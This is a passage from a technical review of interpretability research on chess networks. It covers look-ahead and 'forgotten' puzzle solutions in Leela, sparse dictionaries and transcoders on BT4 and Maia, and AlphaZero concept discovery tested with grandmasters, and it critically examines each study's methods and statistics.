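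During the plateau, the middle layers may be collecting information that the policy head can't yet turn into a good move. Patching the third move's square has a large effect at layer 10, and information from that square reaches the first move's square around layer 12, just when the policy gets much stronger.

The ranking of the legal moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking until about layer 12, while the entropy of the policy stays roughly constant. Most layers have clear preferences, but for different moves from the ones the network ends up with, so the network doesn't start with the right ranking and slowly become more confident in it.

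### Two mates, one played and one dropped

Two puzzles with Black to move show how this can go. In the first, Black sacrifices a knight with 1...Ng3+, White takes it with the h-pawn, and 2...Rh6 is mate. It is almost the mirror image of the sacrifice on g6. In the second, 1...Qxf1+ forces mate on the next move. The table gives the probability of the solution and of some rival moves, in per cent:

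| Policy read after | First puzzle: Ng3+ (solution) | Qg1+ | Rh6 | Second puzzle: Qxf1+ (solution) | Qc8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 6.5 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Layer 6 | 26.7 | 22.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 | 0.0 |
| Layer 9 | 19.0 | 49.0 | 9.4 | 56.1 | 0.0 |
| Layer 11 | 39.1 | 22.4 | 28.3 | 60.3 | 0.1 |
| Layer 12 | 28.0 | 2.7 | 51.7 | 88.3 | 0.1 |
| Layer 13 | 49.2 | 2.1 | 9.6 | 30.6 | 2.4 |
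| Full network | 87.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 37.0 |

In the first puzzle, a queen check that loses the queen ranks first at layers 9 and 10. At layer 12, the top move is Rh6, the mating move played a turn too early. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the rook move ranks first because it pins the h-pawn and threatens the king along the file. Alternatively, if the network stores the third move on its target square, the policy head may read it there as a move to play now, because it scores each move using the squares where the piece starts and lands. A policy from a middle layer could then include moves that the network is representing for later.

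In the second puzzle, the network gives the solution a probability of 88.3 per cent after layer 12, but the last two layers shift its choice to Qc8. This quiet retreat gives up the forced mate and leaves Black losing.

### Solutions that appear and disappear

Sandmann and colleagues studied such cases with a filter much like Jenner's, except that it selected puzzles whose correct first move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. To ensure that the full network could find the rest of the solution, they also required it to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 puzzles, which they call "forgotten". The same gap between middle layers and final output appears in the other Leela networks they checked, though they ran the causal tests on only one.

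Of these puzzles, 87.3 per cent involve a sacrifice. More than three quarters of the solutions are checks and a similar share are captures, but in 68.3 per cent of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. The share of sacrifices is high partly because the filter selects puzzles that a tiny network can't solve. In a fairer comparison, using 10,000 puzzles chosen without that filter, 57 per cent of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26 per cent of the solved ones. The published recovery rates imply that about 450 of the 10,000 were forgotten.

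The early layers favour captures in general, so they will sometimes pick a brilliant sacrifice by accident. In the second puzzle above, Qxf1+ already has 45.7 per cent after layer 0, when the policy plays at about 600 Elo, and two other queen captures share another 39 per cent. Each puzzle gives the network 15 chances to be right, so some forgotten solutions must have started this way, rather than being calculated by a middle layer and rejected by a later one.

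The team therefore repeated Jenner's tests. Patching gave a similar pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes found the third move in up to 79 per cent of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 per cent of solved ones. In the second puzzle, cutting the single link in head 12 lowered the solution's final probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

They also measured how often the solution depended on look-ahead just before the last layer. They used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which the solution ranked first at that point and patching the third move's square had a clear effect. Cutting the link removed the solution from first place in 29.9 per cent of them, compared with 9.8 per cent when they cut the head's other 4,095 weights. Cutting a similar link in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for a matching control. These are lower bounds, because the information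 can take other routes. The results show that look-ahead supported many of the forgotten solutions, but not how many the network reached without it.

### What overrides the solution

In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the solution still ranks first after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward step must be what displaces it. Sandmann and colleagues think training has biased the late layers toward safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. By their measure of which Stockfish concepts a policy favours, the early and middle layers put more weight on the player's own threats and the weakness of the opponent's king, while the late layers put more on keeping the player's own king safe and reducing the opponent's threats.

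The steering experiment described earlier supports this, since making the network respond less to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On the 10,000 general puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 more, but it failed 129 that it had solved before. The change also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it must do more than recover solutions that earlier layers had found. Chess puzzles reward aggressive play, so a network that responds less to threats should solve more of them anyway. The result shows that the network's response to threats can block a solution, but it's weaker evidence that this response blocked each of the recovered ones.

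The policy learns to imitate a search. To check whether it was trained to prefer the quiet move, the team ran the self-play search from training on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1 per cent of the visits went to the solution, so if these positions had come up in training, the target would have been the correct move. In 77.5 per cent of cases, the policy from the second-to-last layer was closer to that target than the final policy was.

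The search can correct the policy because the value head's estimate is much more accurate after the winning move has been played. On average, the estimated chance of winning rises from 21.6 per cent before the move to 75.6 per cent after it. Given enough simulations, the full engine finds the forgotten solutions. It needs more simulations than it would with the second-to-last layer's policy, because the low prior on the winning move delays the search's visits to it. On puzzles that the network already solves, the last layer makes the search faster.

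### Skill and depth in a network that imitates people

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, published in September 2026, studied how each layer's contribution changes with playing strength in Maia-3, a transformer with eight layers and 23 million parameters. Unlike AlphaZero, Maia-3 learned to imitate human players instead of playing itself, chooses moves without search, and takes the skill level to imitate as an input, as Maia-2 does. The study varied this input while keeping the parameters fixed.

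The study switched off each of the 128 attention heads in turn and measured the change in the score of a chosen move. It then computed the average layer, weighted by these effects:

depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the depth for knight forks of king and queen increased by 0.88 layers, and the depths for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks increased by 0.52 to 0.55 layers. All four depths increased at each of the 18 steps.

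The average depth can increase even if the early heads contribute as much as before. If a head in layer 2 has an effect of 0.6 and a head in layer 5 has an effect of 0.2, their average depth, weighted by effect, is 2.75. If only the second effect changes, rising to 0.6, the average becomes 3.5. Similarly, in Maia-3, one head in layer 2 contributes about the same at every rating, while two deeper heads become four to eight times as important for knight forks and account for 30 per cent of the total effect at 2500.

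Attention maps hint at what these heads do. One head's map, in layer 5, follows the knight's moves and is strongest from a valuable piece to a square where a knight would fork it. The study presents this only as a first interpretation, and the maps alone don't show what information the head transfers.

Greater depth in the network doesn't mean it looks more moves ahead. Quiet moves and even blunders shifted deeper as the rating rose, by about a quarter to a third of a layer. When the study subtracted the shift of the best other move in the same position, mates in one, two and three moves had similar extra shifts, with overlapping error ranges, and sacrifices had none. If the deeper heads were calculating longer lines, the longer mates should have shifted more.

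### Look-ahead, patterns or both

Jenner and colleagues use "look-ahead" to mean only that the network represents later moves of the best line and that its choice depends on those representations. Their tests support this for the puzzles they selected, but don't show that the network builds a tree of positions. The team doesn't describe the procedure the network uses.

A network could pass many of the same tests by using learned patterns, without looking ahead. A knight sacrifice that opens the h-file for a rook is a common attack, and the network may have learned it as a single pattern from thousands of games. That pattern has to include the square where the rook gives mate, so a probe could find the square and patching it would impair the network's play, even if the network never worked out the position after the pawn takes the knight.

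The altered boards and the reuse of one head for the third and fifth moves both count against a crude version of this explanation. The boards contain changes that mostly don't affect the tiny network but do affect the large one. But the large network depends on which squares coincide and whether the line ends in mate, which looks more like several specialised routines than a general method of calculation. Cruz says his results can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

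Look-ahead and pattern recognition may overlap. A network with 15 layers can't repeat a calculation indefinitely, as a search can, but it might have learned patterns for single captures, checks and replies, and link a few of them on the way to a move. That would be look-ahead over a short, fixed distance. A more direct test would be to probe for the board after the opponent's reply, for example by checking whether the network represents the h-file as open while the pawn is still on it. The feature graphs that Lin and colleagues draw may also help, because they trace how information about later moves reaches the decision.

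The choice of puzzles limits any conclusion about look-ahead. Jenner's positions have nearly forced lines, contain many sacrifices, and are ones the network solves, so they show what it can do under favourable conditions but not how often it does so in a game. The filter also can't guarantee that a puzzle requires look-ahead, because it relies on the tiny network failing, and a network about 250 times larger can store many patterns that the tiny one can't.

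## Do learned dictionaries of features show more?

Patching and probing both require researchers to guess in advance what to look for. Jenner's team, for example, tested the square where the rook gives mate because they knew the puzzle's solution. A sparse dictionary can be learned without such a guess. It breaks a layer's activations into thousands of recurring patterns, called features, and people then work out what each one means. Matrix factorisation did something similar for AlphaZero, but it reduced 256 channels to 36 factors, whereas a dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has channels.

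### Several meanings in one channel

There are far more facts worth recording about a chess position than there are channels, so a network can't give each fact its own channel. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) summarises one explanation of how networks represent so many facts, which is that they give each fact a direction, meaning a particular mixture of channels. This would work because most of these facts are false on most squares, and a layer has room for many more directions than channels if only a few are in use at once.

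The drawback is that each channel takes part in many directions. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of language models, notes that individual neurons are rarely zero and often respond for several reasons. Researchers disagree about how severe this mixing is.

Here is a toy layer with two channels and three facts:

| Fact about the square | Direction |
|---|---|
| A knight can fork from here | (1, 0) |
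| It is next to an exposed king | (0, 1) |
| It holds a pinned piece | (0.6, 0.8) |

A map of the second channel would show high activations both beside exposed kings and under pinned pieces, so no single name would describe the channel. The activations (0.6, 0.8) could mean either a pinned piece or a weak fork signal together with a fairly strong king signal. A sparse dictionary would represent them as a pinned piece because that takes only one feature.

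### Encode, keep the largest, rebuild

Let x be the list of activations at one square. A common kind of dictionary computes

z = the K largest entries of (Ex + b), with all others set to zero

x̂ = Dz + d

The table E gives every feature a score. The smaller scores are set to zero, and D adds up the directions of the remaining features in proportion to their scores. The terms b and d are constants. Training adjusts E, D, b and d to bring x̂ as close to x as possible over millions of squares. Other dictionaries keep every positive score but penalise their sum, which also pushes most of them to zero.

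In the toy layer with K = 1, we score each feature by multiplying its direction by the activations, channel by channel, and adding the results. For (0.6, 0.8), the scores are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, so the pin has the highest score and the dictionary rebuilds the activations exactly. For (0.6, 1.0), the pin again has the highest score, 1.16, but the dictionary rebuilds the activations as (0.70, 0.93). The error has a length of 0.12, about 10 per cent of the length of the original.

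A picture of the pin feature would show 1.16 on that square but not the remainder, which could be noise or a faint sign that the king is exposed. Reconstruction error measures how much of the layer is missing from the pictures, but we can't tell from it whether the missing part affects the move.

### Comparing good and bad continuations

In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Yoann Poupart looked for features connected with plans. Poupart used a convolutional Leela network with 256 channels and a dictionary of 2,048 features, about 73 of them active at a time. For each starting position, Poupart used the network's own outputs to choose one continuation that they rated as good and one that they rated as worse.

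The dictionary received the activations from the starting position together with those from a later position in one of the two continuations. Poupart divided its features into a common group c and a differentiating group d, and added a penalty during training:

Σ |c⁺ − c⁻| + Σ d⁺d⁻

The plus sign marks the good continuation and the minus sign the worse one. The first sum is zero when every common feature has the same strength in both continuations. Since strengths are never negative, the second sum is zero only when no differentiating feature is active in both. A differentiating feature with strengths of 2 and 0 adds nothing to the penalty, while one with strengths of 2 and 1 adds 2.

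One of the features seems to concern the safety of pieces, and another concerns threats by rooks. Poupart says these examples are cherry-picked, and also shows features that went wrong. One responds mostly to the corner square a1. Another is active on almost the whole board in one line of play and blank in a different position, so the dictionary seems to have memorised that line.

The separation was also weak. Poupart trained a probe on the differentiating features to tell which kind of continuation a position came from. Its predictions of "good" were correct 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 54.1 per cent for the common features, which should carry no such information. Poupart writes that the common features did better, but the paper's table shows the reverse. The dictionary also left about a fifth of the variance in the activations unexplained.

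### Using the rules as an answer key

In chess, a program can label millions of positions with facts such as "there is a knight on f3", and a researcher can check every feature in a dictionary against those labels. This helps show how good the whole dictionary is, which hand-picked boards can't do.

Karvonen and colleagues did this with a language model that had learned chess from 16 million human games written out as lists of moves. It is not an AlphaZero-type network and never receives the board as input. Two measures of a match recur in this work. Precision is the share of a feature's activations for which the fact is true. Recall is the share of the fact's occurrences for which the feature is active. The F1 score combines them:

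F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The team found the best-matching feature for each combination of piece and square and averaged the F1 scores, a measure they call coverage. They also tried to rebuild the entire board using only features that had a precision of at least 0.95 in a separate set of games. These are the best scores from the many dictionaries they trained:

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
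|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Dictionary, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The features reflect something the network learned, because the same method finds almost nothing in a random network. But the probes recover facts that the dictionaries miss, so a missing feature is poor evidence that a network lacks the concept. The gap between 0.48 and 0.85 probably arises because the dictionary often splits a fact among several features. Each may respond to a knight on f3 only in certain arrangements of pieces, so no single feature finds all such knights, but together they find most of them.

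### Dictionaries for every layer of BT4

Both studies decomposed activations at isolated points in a network. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues decomposed all 15 layers of BT4, the Leela transformer. BT4's policy is strong even without search, and it won all five games against a human player rated above 2100.

The team trained two dictionaries for each layer, one for the attention step and one for the feed-forward step. The feed-forward dictionary is a transcoder, which predicts the step's output from its input, so its features describe what the step computes. A dictionary that rebuilds its own input would also pick up facts that pass through unchanged.

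For attention, the team used a method from *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), which developed it for language models to separate jobs that ordinary attention heads share. Each feature has its own attention weights and takes a single number from each square. Its strength at square i is

zᵢ = Σ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight that square i gives to square j, and vⱼ is the number at square j. Multiplying the two gives each square's contribution, which an ordinary attention map leaves out. If h4 has a weight of 24 per cent and a value of 0.1, it contributes 0.024. If d3 has a weight of only 5 per cent but a value of 4, it contributes 0.2. An attention map would draw the bolder arrow from h4, while a picture of the contributions draws it from d3.

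Each dictionary has 16,384 features and keeps 30 of them active on each square. The whole network therefore has 491,520 features, with up to 57,600 activations in a single position. In every dictionary, the average error is below 30 per cent of the output's average length, and the features explain more than 60 per cent of the variance. The fit is worst for attention in the middle layers, where the features may fail to represent up to two fifths of what happens.

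The team's interface shows the boards where a feature is strongest, with the active squares in red. For attention features, it also draws arrows between each active square and the squares that contributed most. If a feature is active on every square a bishop can reach, and the arrows all connect to the bishop, a chess player can guess in seconds what the feature represents.

### Checking the names

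Three players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored from 1 to 5 how consistent the active squares looked from board to board. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and individual neurons 2.05. The players saw the attention features without their arrows, which probably lowered that score. The features also seemed more complex than the neurons, averaging 2.25 for transcoder features and 2.54 for attention features against 1.45 for neurons, so their consistency wasn't simply a result of representing trivial facts.

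A consistent feature can still have the wrong name. Lin and colleagues therefore wrote a rule for each of 21 named features and measured how well it predicted the active squares. They counted a feature as active only above 10 per cent of its maximum strength. These are some of the results:

| Proposed meaning | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 0 | 100% | 100% |
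| Square that an opponent's rook defends along its rank | 0 | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Square that the player's own bishop reaches | 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Exchange of queens | 5 | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Square where the opponent's queen threatens mate | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Square where the player's own queen or rook could give mate | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Square that the chosen move starts from | 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |

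The last row shows why both figures are needed. When the feature is active, it is usually on the square of the piece about to move, but it is inactive on more than 98 per cent of such squares. It must respond to a narrower kind of starting square that the rule doesn't capture. Lin and colleagues think many low recall figures have this cause, since a dictionary often splits a broad idea into finer ones. A third of the mate-threat feature's activations also fall outside its rule, so the name is at best approximate.

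The 21 features were selected from nearly half a million. Lin and colleagues report that some features are hard to interpret, especially those active on a large share of squares, and that language models do not yet explain them reliably.

Monroe and colleagues give a less selective sample of features from Maia-3, their network that predicts human moves. They trained a transcoder on two of its layers and described features in numerical order, which is arbitrary. Of the 38 features with published descriptions, six are described as "not interpretable" and one as "not fully interpretable". The descriptions of the other 31 (82 per cent) include an enemy knight pinned by a bishop and a square from which a knight can give check.

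This figure is probably too optimistic for a whole network. The team chose these layers partly because they looked the most interpretable, and based the descriptions on the strongest activations. Some descriptions also combine unrelated ideas. One feature responds to "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option", a mixture that dictionaries are supposed to separate.

### Building a graph for one move

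A list of active features doesn't show which of them affect the move. To find out, Lin and colleagues change the running total h that each layer receives and adds to:

h′ = h + α a w

Here a is the feature's strength on a square, w is its direction and α controls the size of the change. Setting α to −1 removes the feature's contribution. The rest of the network then runs normally.

1. Remove each active feature in turn and record the change in the probability of the chosen move.
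2. Keep the 200 features with the largest effects.
3. For each pair of these in different steps, remove the earlier one and measure the percentage change in the strength of the later one.
4. Draw a link if the change exceeds 10 per cent.

The team then manually groups features with similar meanings to make the graph readable. The grouped graph resembles a flow chart that runs from the pieces to the move.

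Reconstruction errors don't build up from layer to layer, because the experiment alters the real network instead of replacing its layers with dictionaries. But a computation that the dictionaries miss can't appear as a feature in the graph. The method can also miss features that compensate for each other, because removing one of them may change very little.

### A mate in one that ranks second

In the main example, White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen from h3, Qxh7+. White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, and Black's rook on f7 can't recapture because Black's own knight on g7 blocks it. Yet BT4's policy gives Qxh7+ only 28.8 per cent. Its top move is fxg7+, in which a pawn captures the knight, at 35.8 per cent, and it gives 26.1 per cent to Qxd7.

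Lin and colleagues used the graph to choose which features to change:

| Change | Probability of Qxh7+ |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut the links from d3 to h7 in three bishop features | 23.4% |
| Reverse the three bishop features | 0.7% |
| Mark h7 as defended by the rook | 9.3% |
| Remove the pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7% |
| Switch off the feature that detects the pawn on g2 | 90.6% |

The three bishop features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry the information that the bishop controls h7. Their directions are very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, where 1 means identical and random pairs average 0.17. Cutting all three links lowers the mating move's probability by only about five percentage points, so other features must carry much of the same information. The drop to 0.7 per cent occurs with α at −2, which goes well beyond removing the features because it makes them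 contribute the opposite of their usual signal.

The test with the rook is the most informative of the five. One layer-0 feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank. In this position it is active on g7, where the knight stands, but not on h7 behind it. The team copied the feature's strength from g7 to h7 and left the board unchanged. A layer-8 feature that marks targets for the queen became inactive on h7, a layer-13 feature for mating squares fell by 31.5 per cent, and Qxh7+ lost most of its probability in the policy. These changes are expected if the layer-0 feature represents a rook's defence, since the rook could then take the queen. Copying an unrelated feature to h7 would show how much of the drop comes from disturbing that square.

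### What the pawn on g2 explains

The policy finds the checkmate once the pawn is removed, which is surprising because the pawn plays no part in the mate. Switching off the feature that detects the pawn has nearly the same effect, which confirms that the network's information about this pawn passes mainly through that feature.

Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 puts too much weight on defence. The pawn protects the queen on h3, and a feature for queen exchanges tends to be stronger when the queen is protected. Turning off the pawn's detector reduces this feature by 37 per cent on h3. They argue that the network treats White's position as secure and so favours a cautious move over the attack.

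Further tests give this account only modest support. Pushing the queen-exchange feature down directly, even with α at −2, raised the probability of Qxh7+ by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 for the pawn's detector. Copying a signal that marks a threat from Black's rook to g7 lowered the probability of fxg7+ by 3.2 points. If an unprotected queen made the network more likely to move it, the probability of Qxd7 should also have risen when the pawn disappeared, but it fell from 26.1 to 0.6 per cent.

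Removing the pawn raises the raw score from which the probability of Qxh7+ is calculated by 1.55, which alone would have brought the probability to about 66 per cent. The rest of the increase comes from the scores of fxg7+ and Qxd7, which fall by 4.55 and 3.37. Some of that fall may be sensible, because White's queen and king are less safe without the pawn. Switching off the detector can't rule this out, since the network then evaluates the position as if the pawn were missing. The experiments locate the information that changes the network's decision, but excessive caution remains a hypothesis about why it does so.

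The position is also unusual, because BT4 fails on only about 80 of the 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles in the team's test, a success rate of 99.6 per cent. The team mainly studies moves with a probability above 25 per cent, because the graphs for those moves are clearer. The error would hardly matter with search, because Qxh7+ has a high prior of 28.8 per cent and the rules would score it as a win as soon as the search tried it.

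Other graphs cover moves that BT4 gets right. In one, as in Jenner's example, a knight is sacrificed on g6 and a rook then mates on h4. The graph contains features for the pawn that controls g6 and for the rook's attack from h4, and a feature in the last layer brings the information about h4 back to g6. The pawn feature adds part of Black's reply to the earlier evidence of look-ahead, but the graph still doesn't show whether the network represents the board after the pawn captures.

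### Why two candidate moves share few features

Lin and colleagues also compared the graphs of the two most probable moves in many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of features the two sets share by the total number of different features in them. If the sets share 13 features, they contain 187 different ones, so the overlap is 13/187, or about 7 per cent.

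| Positions | Average overlap | Roughly how many of 100 shared |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| The top move leads by at least 80 points | 1.63% | 3 |
| The top move leads by at most 20 points | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Random sets of features | 0.17% | 0.3 |

The policy head helps explain the low overlap, because information about two moves with different starting and landing squares must be in different places by the last layer. Moves by the same piece share a starting square and have about twice the average overlap. In 1,000 random positions, the features' effects became steadily more concentrated on the chosen move's two squares, and nearly all of them were there by the last layer.

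Lin and colleagues interpret this as parallel reasoning about the candidate moves. Their interpretation is supported by the finding that removing a feature changes later features in the same move's graph far more than those in the rival move's graph. In positions with a clear favourite, the averages are 67.1 per cent for the same move's graph and 1.8 per cent for the rival's.

The difference between clear and close decisions may arise partly because the move probabilities must sum to one. When two moves share most of the probability, anything that raises one must lower the other, so the same feature can rank among the most influential for both. A ranking of the top 100 features also leaves out those that help many moves a little, such as a general estimate of king safety.

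These results concern one network, and Lin and colleagues say it is not yet known whether they generalise to other designs. *Playing Dumb* gives larger-scale evidence that dictionary features can affect moves, but in Maia-2, which imitates human players. The study used positions where Maia-2 blunders when imitating a weak player but finds the best move when imitating a strong one. The study then strengthened features that matched a relevant concept, such as a threat to a particular piece.

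Strengthening the selected features raised Maia-2's share of best moves at the lowest skill level from 14.4 to 42.7 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent for randomly chosen features. Retraining only the output layer raised it to 82.8 per cent, so the activations contained much more usable information than the selected features brought out. The test also favoured the method because it used positions in which the weak player had overlooked the concept being strengthened. Strengthening the same features may therefore not improve Maia-2's moves in ordinary positions.

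## Can inspection reveal chess ideas that humans did not have?

Probes would miss a chess idea that no human has had, and a dictionary would probably leave it among the uninterpretable features. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to get round this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They looked for new ideas in AlphaZero's activations and, instead of naming them, tested whether grandmasters could learn them from examples. Most of the team worked at DeepMind, so they could study AlphaZero itself. The preprint appeared in October 2023.

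### A direction that separates two plans

The team treats a concept as a direction in a layer's activations that helps to explain why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another. From a given position, they take the line of play that the tree search favours and another line that it valued less or visited less often. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the favoured line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of the rejected one. The direction v solves this problem:

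minimise Σ |vⱼ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Minimising the sum of the absolute weights sets most of them to zero, as the penalty on McGrath's probes does. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the team reverses the inequality. They skip pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because the search's choice between them may be arbitrary.

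The following example has only two activations. It requires a gap of at least 1 because an all-zero direction would satisfy the inequality as written.

| Comparison | Favoured line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Step 2 | (4, 1) | (3, 1.5) | (1, −0.5) |
| Step 2, another rejected line | (4, 1) | (4.5, 0) | (−0.5, 1) |

For the first two rows, the solution is v = (1, 0), with gaps of 2 and 1, so the first activation alone separates the lines. The third row comes from a rejected line that branches off from the favoured line one move later. For this row, (1, 0) gives a gap of −0.5, so it no longer works. The solution for all three rows is (2, 2), with gaps of 6, 1 and 1, and the concept now depends equally on both activations. Schut's team adds later branches like this one to rule out directions that fit the first pair of lines by chance.

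A real layer has up to 16,384 activations, far more than the number of comparisons, so some direction will almost always fit the comparisons. A direction is therefore evidence of an idea only if it also separates favoured from rejected lines in other positions. The team uses the positions where it does so as teaching examples and calls them prototypes. Poupart's contrastive dictionary builds on the same comparison of good and bad lines.

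### Where to look for something new

To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, the team went through its games and kept positions where two versions, 75 Elo apart, preferred different moves.

The researchers chose the layers by comparing AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. They ran 17,184 positions from each source through the network and measured the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions they span. In layer 19, the last before the output heads, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones. In layer 23, which belongs to the policy head, it was 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for the human ones. The raw input had a slightly lower rank for AlphaZero's games, 728 against 730, so the difference doesn't seem to come from a greater variety of boards.

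Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. A more ordinary explanation is that the network trained on positions like those in its own games, so it may represent them in finer detail even where people understand them well.

### Can a weaker network learn it?

The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. This student is the latest version whose top move agrees with the final network's in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's prototypes. The team trains the student on some of the prototypes, which moves its policy towards the final network's, and then tests it on prototypes it hasn't seen.

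A stronger teacher could improve a student with almost any positions, so other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They improved much less than the students trained on prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, those students reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary training. Schut and colleagues report that the choice of student removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

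Students taught with prototypes also did better on random positions than students taught with random positions, so part of their gain must be general. The prototypes seem to be good training material even for positions that don't involve the concept, which matters for interpreting the results with people.

### Is it missing from human games?

The second filter measures novelty. The team derives a set of basic directions from the activations for human games and another from those for AlphaZero's games. They rebuild v as well as they can from the same number of directions, k, in each set, and compare the squared errors:

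novelty = error with human games − error with AlphaZero's games

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the human games supply the direction (1, 0) and AlphaZero's games supply (0, 1). The error is 0.64 for the human games and 0.36 for AlphaZero's, so the novelty, which is the difference between them, is 0.28. A concept passes if its novelty is positive for every k the team tries. This filter removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first one. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

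The novelty filter is lenient because it accepts any positive difference. It also compares AlphaZero with the games people have played, not with the ideas they know, so a manoeuvre that coaches teach but players rarely get to use could count as new. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is partly subjective, and argue that a familiar idea such as a sacrifice can still be new in a setting where people wouldn't think of it.

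### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

The Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names the four grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh. All have held a world title, though Hou's was the women's title and Vachier-Lagrave's was in blitz. Kramnik had already worked with DeepMind on AlphaZero, so its style was not new to him. The published results don't show which grandmaster each result belongs to.

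Each player received three or four concepts, different from the other players' concepts, and went through three phases:

1. The player solved four puzzles for each concept.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The players never saw a name or description of a concept. Each player attempted 36 to 48 puzzles by the paper's count, but the second phase repeated the puzzles from the first, so each saw about 24 to 32 different positions. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

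| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the last change as 6 points, which would be correct for a score of 7 out of 16. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

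### A bishop that goes to g5 and back to e3

In one puzzle from the first phase, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3 for White, which develops a bishop and fights for the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5 instead. If Black attacks the bishop with 9...h6, it retreats to e3, and the position is the same as after the grandmaster's move except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

The pawn's position determines whether a later queen sacrifice works for White. Black castles, and a series of captures brings White's queen to d4 (11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4). Black then moves a knight to g4, which exposes the queen to a bishop. White takes the knight with 13.hxg4, giving up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six. White has no immediate win and continues developing. White is better with the pawn on h6, because Black's king is vulnerable, but would be losing with the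 pawn on h7.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term aims, often by placing the pieces better. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero plays the quiet queen move 21.Qd2 and later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. They concede that it may not be clear what the two positions have in common. They also drew a graph linking the direction to concepts that people have labelled, most notably space and recapturing pieces. Both are so broad that they could apply to a large share of chess positions.

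*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* questions whether the grandmaster lacked a concept. Strong players often see a familiar idea in a position but reject it because they miss a critical move when calculating. This explanation fits the puzzle well, because provoking a pawn move is a standard technique, as Schut and colleagues also say, and the case for 9.Bg5 depends heavily on a queen sacrifice four moves later. A player who overlooks 13.hxg4 has much less reason to prefer 9.Bg5.

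The player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. In their commentary, the grandmasters valued what they saw. One called 21.Qd2 "a useful move" but found the follow-up unnatural. The third phase tested whether players could find the next plan themselves, which is different from appreciating one after seeing it.

### What the gains could mean

The team assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random, so the third-phase puzzles weren't systematically easier. They could still have been easier by chance in some sets, because each set had only four puzzles.

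Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. The 13 changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight rises and two falls, so their standard error must be at least 0.32, and the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. That would still be fairly unlikely by chance if the 13 results were independent, but they come from only four players. If each player had been as likely to get worse as to improve, all four would have improved one time in 16.

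Even if the gain is real, the players may not have learned the concepts. The paper describes no control group, so they may have improved through practice. They may also have learned what sort of answer to expect. The puzzles come from positions where AlphaZero's preferred move had changed late in training, and many of the solutions are quiet or strange-looking. After a dozen of them, a grandmaster might reasonably distrust the natural move and look for an odder one, which would raise the score on any puzzle chosen in the same way.

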